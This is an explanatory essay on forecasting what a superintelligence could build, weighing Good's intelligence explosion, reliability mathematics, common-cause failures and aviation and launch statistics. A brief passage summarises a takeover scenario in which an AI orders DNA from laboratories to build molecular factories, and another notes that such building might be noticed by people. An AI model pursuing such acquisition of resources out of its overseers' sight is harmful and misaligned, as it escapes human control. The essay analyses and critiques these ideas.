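# Forecasting what a more capable intelligence could build from the record of engineering success

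## What is the argument from engineering success?

The argument from engineering success uses the historical record of engineering to forecast what a mind more capable than any human could build. Medieval masons built some towers and vaults that fell down, while engineers today make computer chips with billions of parts that run for years without a fault. Some writers credit much of that improvement to better thinking, and conclude that a mind that thinks better still would succeed at projects where human engineers fail, often with very few trials. The argument appears mostly in writing about artificial intelligence, by people who expect machines to become minds of this kind. It is about what such a mind could build, which is a separate question from when one will exist.

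The usual name for such a mind is a superintelligence: a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. That definition covers thinking and nothing else. It leaves open how much the thinking would achieve in a workshop or on a building site, and the argument from engineering success is an attempt to fill the gap. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Engineers have made ever more complicated things work.
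2. Much of that gain came from better reasoning, which means fewer errors in the work and more accurate models of how materials, forces and parts behave.
3. A more capable mind would make fewer errors still, and would have better models still.
4. So it would succeed where people fail, often with fewer trials.

A list of successes cannot establish that engineers have made increasingly complicated things work, however obvious it seems, because museums keep the machines that worked. A fair test also counts the failures and measures whether the success rate held up as projects grew harder.

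The claim that better reasoning caused the gain is more open to dispute, because engineers today also have finer instruments, purer materials, more money and detailed records of past accidents. If most of the improvement in some machine came from accident investigations, a cleverer designer could learn from those records, as any student does, but would have no such records for a machine that nobody has yet run.

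A more capable mind would reason better almost by definition. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) asks two questions that the definition doesn't settle: how much more capable than humans an AI could become, and how easily it could acquire the extra capability. Sotala looks for answers in research on human expertise and intelligence. The human mind was then the only kind for which researchers had much data.

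The four steps also rest on an unstated assumption that when people fail at a project, they fail for lack of thought. Some projects surely do fail for that reason, but others fail because people lack a material or ten years of careful measurements, and some are physically impossible. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that skill has a ceiling in certain domains, including predicting what a human brain will do, and that "unbounded cognitive ability does not imply unbounded skill" in dealing with the world. If such ceilings limit many of the projects that people care about, all the premises can be true and the conclusion still false.

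### Three things that might be improving

The word "success" in this argument can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse. Reliability is the probability that a thing or a step works as specified under stated conditions, such as the probability that a lift motor runs for ten years in normal use. First-try success means that a new design works the first time anyone builds it and uses it as a whole. Reach is the hardest or longest project that a designer can complete with a stated probability. The choice of probability matters a good deal, since a designer who has an even chance of finishing a year-long project may have a 99% chance of finishing only a week-long one.

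Suppose someone bakes the same loaf every Saturday. In the first year ten loaves come out flat or burnt, and in the tenth year one does. The baker became much more reliable through repetition, by learning that this oven runs hot at the back and that this flour needs more water. Engineers call the same process in products reliability growth, which is the fall in a product's failure rate as people test it and repair its faults. Now a friend asks for croissants, which the baker has never made. Some knowledge of dough carries over, so the odds are better than a beginner's, but nobody would put them at 51 in 52, because there is no record of croissants to extrapolate from. The record of loaves is an even poorer guide to a four-tier wedding cake for two hundred guests, because the cake takes two days of work and one slip can spoil all of it.

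Reach can also grow fast while reliability looks flat to an outsider. A baker who accepts harder commissions every year, for example, may spoil the same share of them each year. A flat failure rate among rocket builders or chip makers would be equally hard to interpret without knowing what they were attempting.

A long decline in the failure rate of familiar products does not by itself support a forecast that first attempts at unfamiliar ones will be brilliant. The link usually proposed is step accuracy, the probability of getting one step of a longer task right. A long project needs many steps to go right, so a small gain in step accuracy can make considerably longer projects feasible. Whether it also brings first-try success depends on where the errors come from. Careful checking catches a slip in arithmetic, but not a false belief about how hot the new oven runs.

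### Predicting success without predicting the method

One might object that nobody can forecast the work of a mind cleverer than their own. If people could foresee a superintelligence's design for a new engine, they could build the engine themselves. Defenders of the argument usually respond with an example from chess.

Stockfish 17 is a chess program much stronger than any human player. A person would have to play at least as well as it does to predict its moves, but anybody can predict that it will win. This example comes from *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A footnote explains how a person can be confident of the result without knowing the moves, even though everyone knows the rules and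 the rules settle the outcome of every sequence of moves. No player can see all the consequences of the rules, and a stronger player sees more of them. When Stockfish makes a move that looks odd, the onlooker has probably missed a fact about the position.

In another version by Yudkowsky, a ten-year-old about to play a first game of chess doubts that the opponent, former world champion Magnus Carlsen, will win, and demands to know what trick Carlsen will use. The investor Paul Graham wrote that this had clarified a worry about AI, which is that it is hard to predict how a much smarter opponent might win. *AI #13*, a newsletter issue from May 2023, reproduces both remarks.

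The comparison shows that not knowing how a project would succeed is a weak reason for thinking it would fail, so a sceptic who asks for the blueprint is asking for too much. But the comparison is weaker when the obstacle is nature rather than another player.

A chess program has all the rules of chess, which are few and fixed. Engineers work with rules that they know only in part, or know in principle but cannot compute with. Quantum mechanics governs the atoms in a weld, for example, but an engineer who wants to know when the weld will crack tests it. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that most of the knowledge needed to build molecular-scale machines is specific to those machines and comes only from experiments on them. That claim is disputed separately.

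Chess is also unusually easy to practice. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* recounts how AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind revealed in 2017, learned without any human games and beat Stockfish decisively after less than 24 hours of training, spread over many processors. A practice game of chess is the same as a real game, but a simulated bridge differs from a real one wherever the simulation is wrong, and a designer who trained only in the simulator would learn its mistakes. The essay concludes from chess programs that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". Starting resources matter even in chess, which requires only thought. A player left with a lone king against a king and queen will lose to any competent opponent, however well the player moves the king.

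The chess comparison supports forecasts about contests between a superintelligence and people more than forecasts about what a superintelligence could build. To win, a chess player only needs to be better than the opponent, but a surgeon who is better than every other surgeon still loses a patient whose disease has no treatment. Confidence in Stockfish also rests on an enormous record of games it has already played, and nobody has such a record for a superintelligence.

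### Where the argument comes from

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument depends on counting design as an intellectual activity. It considers only the effect of better reasoning on designing machines and leaves out the physical work of building them.

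Good thought the explosion was unquestionable. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes Good's paragraph and asks how much additional thinking results when a mind uses its thinking, or the money its thinking has earned, to make minds that are larger, faster or better designed. He calls this result the returns on cognitive reinvestment. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky cites, called the crucial condition for the explosion a proportionality thesis: an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

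Yudkowsky begins with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. The reaction in such a pile depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows on its own if k is above one. Fermi had calculated that k would pass one between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. With the layers in place, the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off. Fermi then predicted that after the next pull the count would keep climbing, although the earlier pattern suggested it would level off again. It did keep climbing, with k at 1.0006, and doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

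Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, but the episode is still directly relevant to the argument as engineering history. The project really did succeed on the first try, and Fermi judged the decisive moment correctly because he understood neutrons, even though the previous readings were misleading. But that understanding came from earlier experiments, and the team approached the critical point in small steps with the instruments running. It is hard to say how much of the success came from better reasoning and how much from careful trial.

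The same number, k, gives three scenarios when applied to minds. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below one because most problems require exponentially more computation for each equal gain in performance. Work of amount w then returns only log(w), and reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)). Using the natural logarithm, a million units of work return about 13.8 units, and adding those to the original million still gives a return of about 13.8. Reinvestment therefore adds almost nothing, and millions of artificial von Neumanns would achieve only logarithmically more than one.

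In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above one, as the long exponential growth of the world economy might suggest, and AI gradually speeds up that growth. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted economies with doubling times between a month and a year.

In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above one. One piece of evidence Yudkowsky offers for this is that human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote. He also argues that people have never been able to use their inventions to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could.

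These scenarios concern minds that make minds. The argument from engineering success needs a similar curve for everything else a mind might make, and the two curves could differ. A program that rewrites its own code can test the change within seconds, while a new alloy may need months of fatigue testing. In the paper's explosion scenario, self-improvement leads straight into building other things. The AI improves itself until it can predict protein structures, a problem that DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely solved for natural proteins. It then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver in 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. The scenario combines a forecast of very long reach with something close to first-try success, and its timetable leaves little room for failed batches.

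### The forecasts at stake

People also make the argument without mentioning self-improvement. In *What if he just said "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?"*, a forum exchange about such molecular factories, one participant tells a sceptic that the same kind of doubt would have ruled out the automobile in 1600, because nobody could see how the engineers of the day might build one. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that something is impossible because they can't imagine how to do it. But the example relies on hindsight, since a doubter in 1600 would also have dismissed perpetual motion, correctly. The automobile also took almost three more centuries and many failed machines, so its arrival is no evidence that a difficult thing comes quickly or at the first attempt.

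In 2023 Yudkowsky posted a long list of examples of what a superintelligence could and could not do, with probability estimates. In *Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability?*, Max H (2023) infers from this list that physics permits almost any rearrangement of the matter and energy in the universe. A superintelligence that started with roughly present human technology could then achieve any particular rearrangement relatively easily, given some time. Max H also takes the list to imply a separate forecast about timing, that people could build such a mind in the near future.

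Max H thinks that people who reject the picture disagree with it along two axes. The first is how much is possible in principle, given unlimited time, resources and intelligence. Examples include whether faster-than-light travel is possible, whether anyone could build a Dyson sphere (a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy), and whether ordinary video and sound could take control of a human brain. The second axis is how easy the possible things are, which Max H measures by the resources, time, data and experiments that even a superintelligence would need. To judge ease, Max H suggests assuming that the superintelligence starts with a computer and an internet connection, on an Earth with today's technology and no rival superintelligence. Max H and Yudkowsky are at the far end of both axes, since they think that most important things are possible and that a superintelligence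 would find them easy. Their readers commonly think that most of these things are possible but would take so much time and material that some would stay out of reach.

Several of those readers made this point. One noted that the world has very few factories for advanced chips, and only one for some chip technologies, despite huge demand, so knowing how to make something is not enough to get it made. Another recalled Charles Babbage, who designed a computer in the nineteenth century but could not get parts made precisely enough for a working prototype. Babbage's case is awkward for the argument because his reasoning was largely sound, but the rest of the economy could not support the design. The same reader allowed that a superintelligence could build its own factories, but said this would take more time and involve more activity for people to notice. A third wanted to add the amount of trial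 and error as a separate dimension, arguing that nearly everything more complicated than a computer program or a simple frictionless object is partly unpredictable. Max H answered that the axis of ease already included experiments, which is fair, though it also shows that the axis combines many separate questions.

Max H acknowledges that when a sceptic shows that one technology would not work, the other side can always reply that a superintelligence would do something the sceptic had not thought of. This is a sensible attitude for someone guarding against an attack, but it is much weaker as support for a forecast, because the other side could give the same reply to any objection, even a sound one. The reply fails against a limit that applies to all methods, such as the conservation of energy, so it is easier to argue about whether a technology is possible than about how easy it would be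 to build. Max H also concedes that the belief in ease is an intuition that is hard to support with rigorous arguments about particular technologies.

Failure records for aircraft, engines and other familiar products can test whether engineers have become more reliable. Where investigators recorded the causes, the records may also indicate how much of the improvement came from better reasoning. Old technology forecasts can be used to test trend extrapolation, which means forecasting by assuming that a measured pattern continues beyond the data. According to *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* (If Anyone Builds It), a straight line that has held for many years often holds for another year or two, but it is hard to know what a given height of the line means in the world. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) discusses extrapolation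 alongside a second method, reasoning from first principles about what makes a task hard. The argument from engineering success uses both methods, since it extends a trend and offers a cause for it.

The most direct way to test whether better models reduce the number of trials is to look at new designs that worked, or failed, on their first full use. However strong the premises are, physical law limits the conclusion, because it applies equally to every designer. The best evidence for the premise that a more capable mind makes fewer errors comes from measurements of AI systems, because researchers can give weaker and stronger systems the same task and count the mistakes. But a grader can check the answers to most of those tasks quickly and cheaply, which is not possible for a new reactor or a new drug.

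## How do small gains in reliability become large gains in reach?

Suppose a project has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the step accuracy. If the steps succeed or fail independently, their probabilities multiply, so the whole project succeeds with probability p^n. Engineers call this the product rule. A designer who gets 99% of steps right will finish a 10-step project about 90% of the time, a 100-step project about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step project about once in 23,000 attempts.

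To get the reach, choose a probability of success, s, and find the n for which p^n equals s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An even chance of success gives ln(0.5), which is about −0.69. When p is close to one, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), where 1 − p is the error rate. The length of project that a designer completes half the time is therefore roughly 0.69/(1 − p).

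| Step accuracy | Error rate | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 100 |

Improving reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the reach ten times as long, because it removes nine of every ten errors. A large gain like this looks small when written as a percentage of steps done right. The reach grows tenfold whether removing those errors takes a week of extra care or a century of metallurgy, because the formula doesn't account for the effort required.

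Requiring a 99% chance of success instead of an even chance divides the reach by ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69, whatever the step accuracy. A designer with an even chance of finishing a project of 250 working days has a 99% chance only with projects shorter than four days. The 99% column, the last in the table, is usually the relevant one for forecasting projects that allow only one attempt.

### From flying bombs to O-rings

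The product rule entered engineering through the German V-1 flying bomb. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) recounts that the first ten V-1s all failed, either exploding on the launching pad or coming down too soon in the English Channel, although their builders had tried hard to use good parts. Robert Lusser analysed the missile and quickly arrived at the rule, which applies to parts in series, meaning parts that must all work for the whole to work. Høyland and Rausand call Lusser a mathematician brought in as a consultant, while the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* says he was part of the V-1 testing programme and went after the war to Redstone Arsenal, a US Army missile centre in Alabama.

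If a missile has 1,000 essential parts and each is 99.5% reliable, the missile works about 0.7% of the time. This could explain ten failures in a row, but so could a single design fault present in all ten missiles. American manufacturers had similar trouble with complicated equipment. They responded by demanding better materials and designs for individual components, and reliability rose, though Høyland and Rausand doubt that anyone there had analysed the problem systematically.

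Fifty years later, the economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) based a theory of wages and growth on the same multiplication. The name comes from the rubber seals whose failure in 1986 destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a vehicle with thousands of other components. In Kremer's model, a worker's skill is the average share of a product's full value that survives the worker's task. A skill of 95% could describe someone who ruins one item in twenty or someone who takes 5% off the value of every item. Output depends on all the skills multiplied together, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. If the workers in two tasks become half as skilled, output falls by 75%.

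Kremer wanted to explain why output per worker differs so much between countries. One of his examples is a study of early twentieth-century textile mills, which found that a cotton worker in New England did as much work as nearly six workers in Greece, Japan, India or China on the same equipment. If making cloth took ten tasks, and output depended on the product of workers' skills at each, workers who were 20% better at every task would produce about six times as much. That is easier to believe than a sixfold difference in skill. Kremer allows that each pattern he discusses may have other causes, and bases his case on how many of them fit his theory.

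Firms in the model also choose how complicated a product to make. A more complicated product is worth more if every task succeeds, but it has more tasks that can go wrong. Let B(n) be the value of output per task when all n tasks succeed, and B′(n) the rate at which that value rises as the firm adds tasks. In equilibrium, a firm adds tasks until −ln(p) = B′(n)/B(n). Better workers have a higher p, which makes −ln(p) smaller, so their firms choose a larger n. Kremer uses this to explain why rich countries specialize in complicated products such as aircraft and poor countries in simpler ones such as textiles.

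Firms with more reliable workers take on more complex projects, so they can fail as often as other firms. Suppose, for illustration, that value per task grows as the square root of the number of tasks, n. The best choice of n is then 0.5/(−ln(p)), where p is the probability that a worker gets a task right. This gives about 50 tasks for workers who get 99% of tasks right and about 500 for workers who get 99.9% right. Both firms succeed about 61% of the time, because the second firm uses all of its workers' extra skill to take on more tasks.

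Kremer points out that the number of tasks depends partly on how the work is described. A waiter who does well 97% of the time could also be described as performing three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill), each with a skill of about 99%. Both descriptions give the same prediction for the whole meal. A figure such as "99% per step" is therefore uninformative unless we know how big the steps are, and two designers' step accuracies are comparable only if their work is divided into similar pieces.

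### Conditions for the product rule

The reach formula is exact only if four things are true:

- Errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely.
- The step accuracy p is the same at every step and for projects of every length.
- Every step is necessary.
- Nobody repairs an error once it has happened.

Where people do make repairs, a fifth condition comes in, which is that somebody notices the error.

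In real projects, the probability of success, p, varies from step to step, and the hardest steps largely determine whether the project succeeds. If a project has 1,000 routine steps that each succeed 99.99% of the time and one step that succeeds 5% of the time, the whole project succeeds about 4.5% of the time. Doing every routine step perfectly would raise that only to 5%. Much of the difficulty of a new kind of engine or drug may lie in a few hard steps that nobody yet knows how to do.

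The step accuracy can also change during a task. A person who repeats a task usually gets better at it, but language models showed the opposite tendency in one experiment. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that errors became more likely after earlier errors. If p is constant, the chance of a fatal error is the same in every unit of a task, however much of it is already done. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate.

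Longer projects may also be harder per step, because their parts interact. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, and one with 200 parts has 19,900. If every part is perfect but each pair has a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal conflict, such as one part overheating the other, the designer has an even chance of success at about 118 parts. Cutting the chance of conflict tenfold raises this to about 373 parts, a little over three times as many, where the simple formula would give ten times as many. Reach then grows only with the square root of the improvement. Engineers try to avoid the problem by dividing a machine into modules that connect at few points, but some kinds of machine are easier to divide this way than others.

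The product rule assumes that every step must succeed, so it makes a project look harder than it is when some steps can go wrong without ruining the result. A wedding cake can still be served with a crooked sugar rose, and Kremer notes that garments with slight flaws sell at half price. *O-ring and foolproof sectors* (Collins, 2013) describes how the economist Garett Jones extended Kremer's theory to include "foolproof" work, in which a mistake does not ruin the product.

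When a project needs every step to succeed, errors with a shared cause do less harm than equally frequent independent errors, because more of them fall on projects that have already failed. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page in the software company's manual, gives the example of two equally strong items that suffer the same shock in transport. A shock that breaks one will probably break the other. If each item survives 90% of the time and the machine needs both, the product rule predicts that the machine will survive 81% of the time, but if the items always fail together, it will survive 90% of the time. Shared causes do great harm, however, when a design relies on one item to cover for the other.

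### Spares, retries and repair

A project with spares can succeed even if a part fails. Suppose a project needs one working pump and has two, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail only 1% of the time. The spare cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, even if nobody knows how to make a better pump.

Repeated attempts work in the same way, spread out over time. Let q be the chance that one attempt at a whole project succeeds. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. When q is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 44 attempts give 99%. When q is 1%, an even chance takes 69 attempts (the same calculation as for the 69 steps earlier), and a 99% chance takes 459. A chemist who can screen thousands of compounds may not mind needing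 that many attempts, but the operator of a new reactor design would.

Repeating one part of a project usually takes much less work than repeating all of it. The designer with 99% step accuracy has one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000 steps without a slip. But if this designer tests the work after every ten steps and redoes any batch that fails, each attempt at a batch succeeds about 90% of the time. A batch then needs 1.1 attempts on average, so the designer finishes all 1,000 steps with about 11% more work than a perfect designer would need. The gain comes entirely from finding errors before they spoil more than ten steps of work, since the designer is no more accurate than before.

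Kremer describes production of this kind in Rembrandt's studio. One assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and if the result was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. Kremer's model predicts that the most skilled workers will work on the last stages, because a mistake there destroys more of other people's work.

These examples all depend on noticing the errors. Someone who gets only 90% of steps right, but catches 99% of the mistakes and redoes those steps, has an even chance of completing about 620 steps. That is nearly the reach of someone with 99.9% accuracy who never checks. So a more capable mind could extend its reach a long way by getting better at checking, even if it made mistakes as often as people do. But a designer can only check for what a test can reveal, and it takes decades to test whether a weld will hold in thirty years, even though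 testing whether it holds today takes minutes.

A benchmark of legal questions shows how much accuracy can depend on recognizing the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same multiple-choice questions to 15 language models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect judge choosing among their answers could have reached that score. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

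### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in January 1952 and published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how far redundancy can make up for unreliable parts. He wanted to know whether someone could build a machine that hardly ever goes wrong from simple switches that each give the wrong output with a small probability ε.

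The basic device is a switch that takes a majority vote. Three copies of a circuit do the same calculation and send their results to the switch, which passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then two or more are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting switch itself can also fail, so the output is wrong with probability

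ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose the switch that takes the majority vote fails 0.5% of the time and each of the three copies is wrong 5% of the time. After one vote, the error is about 1.2%. If three such results go into another vote, it falls to about 0.54%, and further rounds keep it near the switch's own error rate of 0.5%. But if the switch fails at least one time in six, each further round brings the output closer to a coin toss, however good the original inputs were.

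This first scheme roughly triples the number of switches for each additional step in the calculation, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 switches, which von Neumann put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe. He therefore designed a second scheme that replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires, all carrying the same message. The message is yes if at least 93% of the wires are on, and no if at most 7% are on. After each operation, additional switches bring the wires closer to agreement. With switches that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires still malfunctions in about 3% of operations, while a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions in two or three operations out of ten billion.

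Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors. In that time the tubes perform about 1.4 × 10^13 operations, and the machine needs about 14,000 copies of everything. Using 25% more copies makes it 1,600 times as reliable. Under the plain product rule, switches with an error rate of 0.5% would have only an even chance of completing 138 operations without an error.

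If the parts' error rate is above a threshold, about 1% in von Neumann's bundle scheme, no amount of copying brings the chance of malfunction below a fixed level. With better parts, the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so length is hardly an obstacle. A designer can therefore get great reach from mediocre parts by arranging them well. This supports the argument from engineering success, because the arrangement is a product of thought. Von Neumann considered 14,000 copies impractical with the components of his day, but he thought future technology might allow it and that duplication on this scale was not unreasonable for the tiny components of the nervous system.

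His calculations treat each malfunction as independent of the others, though he called it "a good deal more realistic" to assume that malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the machine. He also called a constant error probability unrealistic, because real switches differ from one another and change with time and surroundings. Feedback worried him because a circuit whose output returns to its own input can store a mistake and keep repeating it. To keep errors from becoming correlated, he scrambled the order of the wires in each bundle between stages.

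The scheme also starts from a circuit diagram designed for perfect parts. If the diagram is wrong, 14,000 copies will reliably carry out the wrong calculation.

### Common causes

A common-cause failure is one fault or false belief that defeats several parts or attempts at once. A few of them can cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. For example, a chemical tank might have three safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time when the operators need it. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause, such as a power cut, that cause disables all three safeguards 1% of the time. The remaining failures, at about 9% for each safeguard, coincide with probability 0.09³, or about 0.07%. The total is about 1.1%, or about eleven times the figure for independent failures.

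Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind brings the total only to about 1.0%, and so does making the safeguards more carefully so that their separate failures fall by half. Both measures reduce only the 0.07%, which is a small part of the total. To reduce the rest, the operators need to find out about the power supply.

The fraction is smaller for real equipment. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database of common-cause failures at American nuclear plants. It reports that from 1997 to 2015, about 2% of failure events in groups of two redundant components disabled both, and about 0.5% of those in groups of three disabled all three. Counted the same way, the figure for the tank example is about 3.6%.

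Even half a percent matters a great deal when the parts are reliable. If three pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion demands. At the measured fraction, they fail together about 14 times in a million, which is 14,000 times as often. As individual parts become more reliable, more of the remaining risk comes from what they share.

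The record suggests that engineers have reduced common-cause failures. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 32.8 common-cause events a year at US plants between 1997 and 2001, and 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. The counts do not show how much of the fall came from better design and how much from removing faults found in service. The paper also sorts failures by origin. Across all the equipment, a failure that begins inside a component, such as through wear, is about half as likely as the average failure to be shared with other components. A failure caused by a design, manufacturing or installation error is 40 to 80% more likely than average to be shared, and one caused by the surroundings, such as heat or debris, is two to three times as likely, or more. This makes sense because two pumps built from the same drawings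 and standing in the same room share design errors and surroundings but wear out separately.

Minds that check one another can also fail from a common cause. When the models in the Colombian law benchmark got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, which is why the vote did so badly. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), N votes that have a correlation of ρ with one another are worth only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.25, fifteen votes are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under four. Voting can still work when the errors are spread among many possible wrong answers, since the right answer may then win with less than half the votes.

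*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more of their errors if they were individually accurate, and also if they came from the same developer. Part of this overlap may be harmless, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and good models may prefer those. But the finding counts against the idea that a superintelligence could make its work safe by having a thousand copies of itself review it. The copies would catch one another's random slips, but they would be much less likely to catch a mistake that follows from something they all believe.

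Challenger is a case of this kind, although Kremer used it to illustrate a chain of separate tasks. Each joint in the shuttle's boosters had two O-rings, the second as a back-up for the first. Cold made the rubber of both less springy, so the back-up was weakest on the morning it was needed. The managers who approved the launch believed that the joints would hold at that temperature, but they would not have held even with more careful assembly.

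A false belief affects the chance of success differently from a slip in a single step. Let b be the probability that some belief on which the whole design rests is false, and assume that the project fails if it is. The chance of success is then (1 − b) × p^n, where p is the accuracy of each step and n is the number of steps. If b is 20%, the chance cannot exceed 80%, even if the designer carries out every step perfectly. At 99% step accuracy, the project length with a 50% chance of success falls from 69 steps to 47. A project of about ten steps would have a 90% chance of success if b were zero, but when b is 20%, no project can reach 90%, however accurate its steps are.

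The same ceiling applies to further attempts. With an independent 10% chance each time, 44 attempts gave a 99% chance of at least one success, but if there is also a 20% chance that all of them rest on the same false belief and so fail, the figure drops to 79%. It is higher only if the early failures reveal the belief and the designer changes it.

A more capable mind would presumably hold fewer false beliefs as well as make fewer slips, so b would fall too. We can't use the product rule to estimate how far b would fall, because the rule only relates the rate of slips to reach. The value of b depends on what the designer knows about the world, and gaining that knowledge may take experiments.

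## Have engineers become more reliable over time?

Airlines have the best long record of improvement. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared deaths with passenger boardings on commercial flights since 1968. They found, as MIT News reports, that flying has become about twice as safe in each decade. The figures in newmobility.news' *MIT* (2024) run as follows:

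| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |

In 2018–2022, about one air passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings, which made flying some 39 times safer than in 1968–1977. Barnett says the risk has kept falling by about 7% a year, even though one might expect it to reach a floor.

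Crash counts show the same trend as death counts. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which covers jets from 1959 to 2025, reports that the rate of fatal accidents per departure fell by 60% between the last two decades, while departures rose by 22%. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, including flights by propeller aircraft with turbine engines as well as jets.

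These figures mostly reflect established designs, since nearly all of the about 33 million jet departures in 2025 were on designs that had already flown for years. They also reflect the work of pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes the safety gains to new technology in each generation of aircraft and to continuous small improvements, but an aircraft maker has an interest in that explanation.

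The Boeing 737's fatal crash rate fell over its first three generations, then rose with the fourth. The first generation had 0.87 fatal crashes per million departures (counting only those that destroyed the aircraft), the second 0.27 and the third 0.08. The fourth, the 737 MAX, has had 0.27. Investigators traced both of its crashes, in 2018 and 2019, to the same design fault, new flight-control software that relied on a single sensor. This shared cause makes luck a poor explanation for the higher rate, although an aircraft with the third generation's rate would have two or more crashes in as many departures about 12% of the time.

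### Rockets

Rockets quickly became more reliable until the 1980s, then stopped improving. Data Journalist Agent, an AI system that writes data journalism, finds that 28 of the 52 attempts (54%) to reach orbit between 1957 and 1959 failed. The failure rate fell to 13% in the 1960s, 5.1% in the 1970s and 2.9% in the 1980s. It then stayed between 3% and 5% in every decade until the data end in 2018.

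Launch failure rates have been slightly lower in the latest years. Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* reports that 6% of launches failed in 2023 and 3% (8 of 259) in 2024. *Satellite statistics*, on astronomer Jonathan McDowell's website Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 8 failures in 329 attempts in 2025 and 6 in 226 in 2026 up to September.

Much of the recent gain in launch reliability comes from one rocket, SpaceX's Falcon 9. It flew 165 times in 2025, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026). That year, 2 of 181 American launches (1.1%) failed to reach orbit, compared with 6 of 148 (4.1%) from all other countries. The worldwide failure rate falls when a proven rocket makes a larger share of the flights, even if no other rocket becomes more reliable.

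### Duane's rule

Reliability growth through testing and repair often follows a regular pattern. In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted failures against operating time for several products, including aircraft generators and a jet engine. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to straight lines. If N(T) is the number of failures in the first T hours, then

N(T)/T = K × T^(−α)

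The left side is the cumulative failure rate, which is total failures divided by total hours so far. K sets the product's starting level, and the growth exponent α sets how fast the rate falls.

Suppose α is 0.4 and a new pump has failed 20 times in its first 1,000 hours of testing, or once every 50 hours. Ten times the testing multiplies the cumulative failure rate by 10^(−0.4), a drop of about 60%. After 10,000 hours the pump will have failed about 80 times, or once every 126 hours. The current rate is lower because the cumulative rate includes the early failures. It is 1 − α times the cumulative rate, or one failure every 209 hours.

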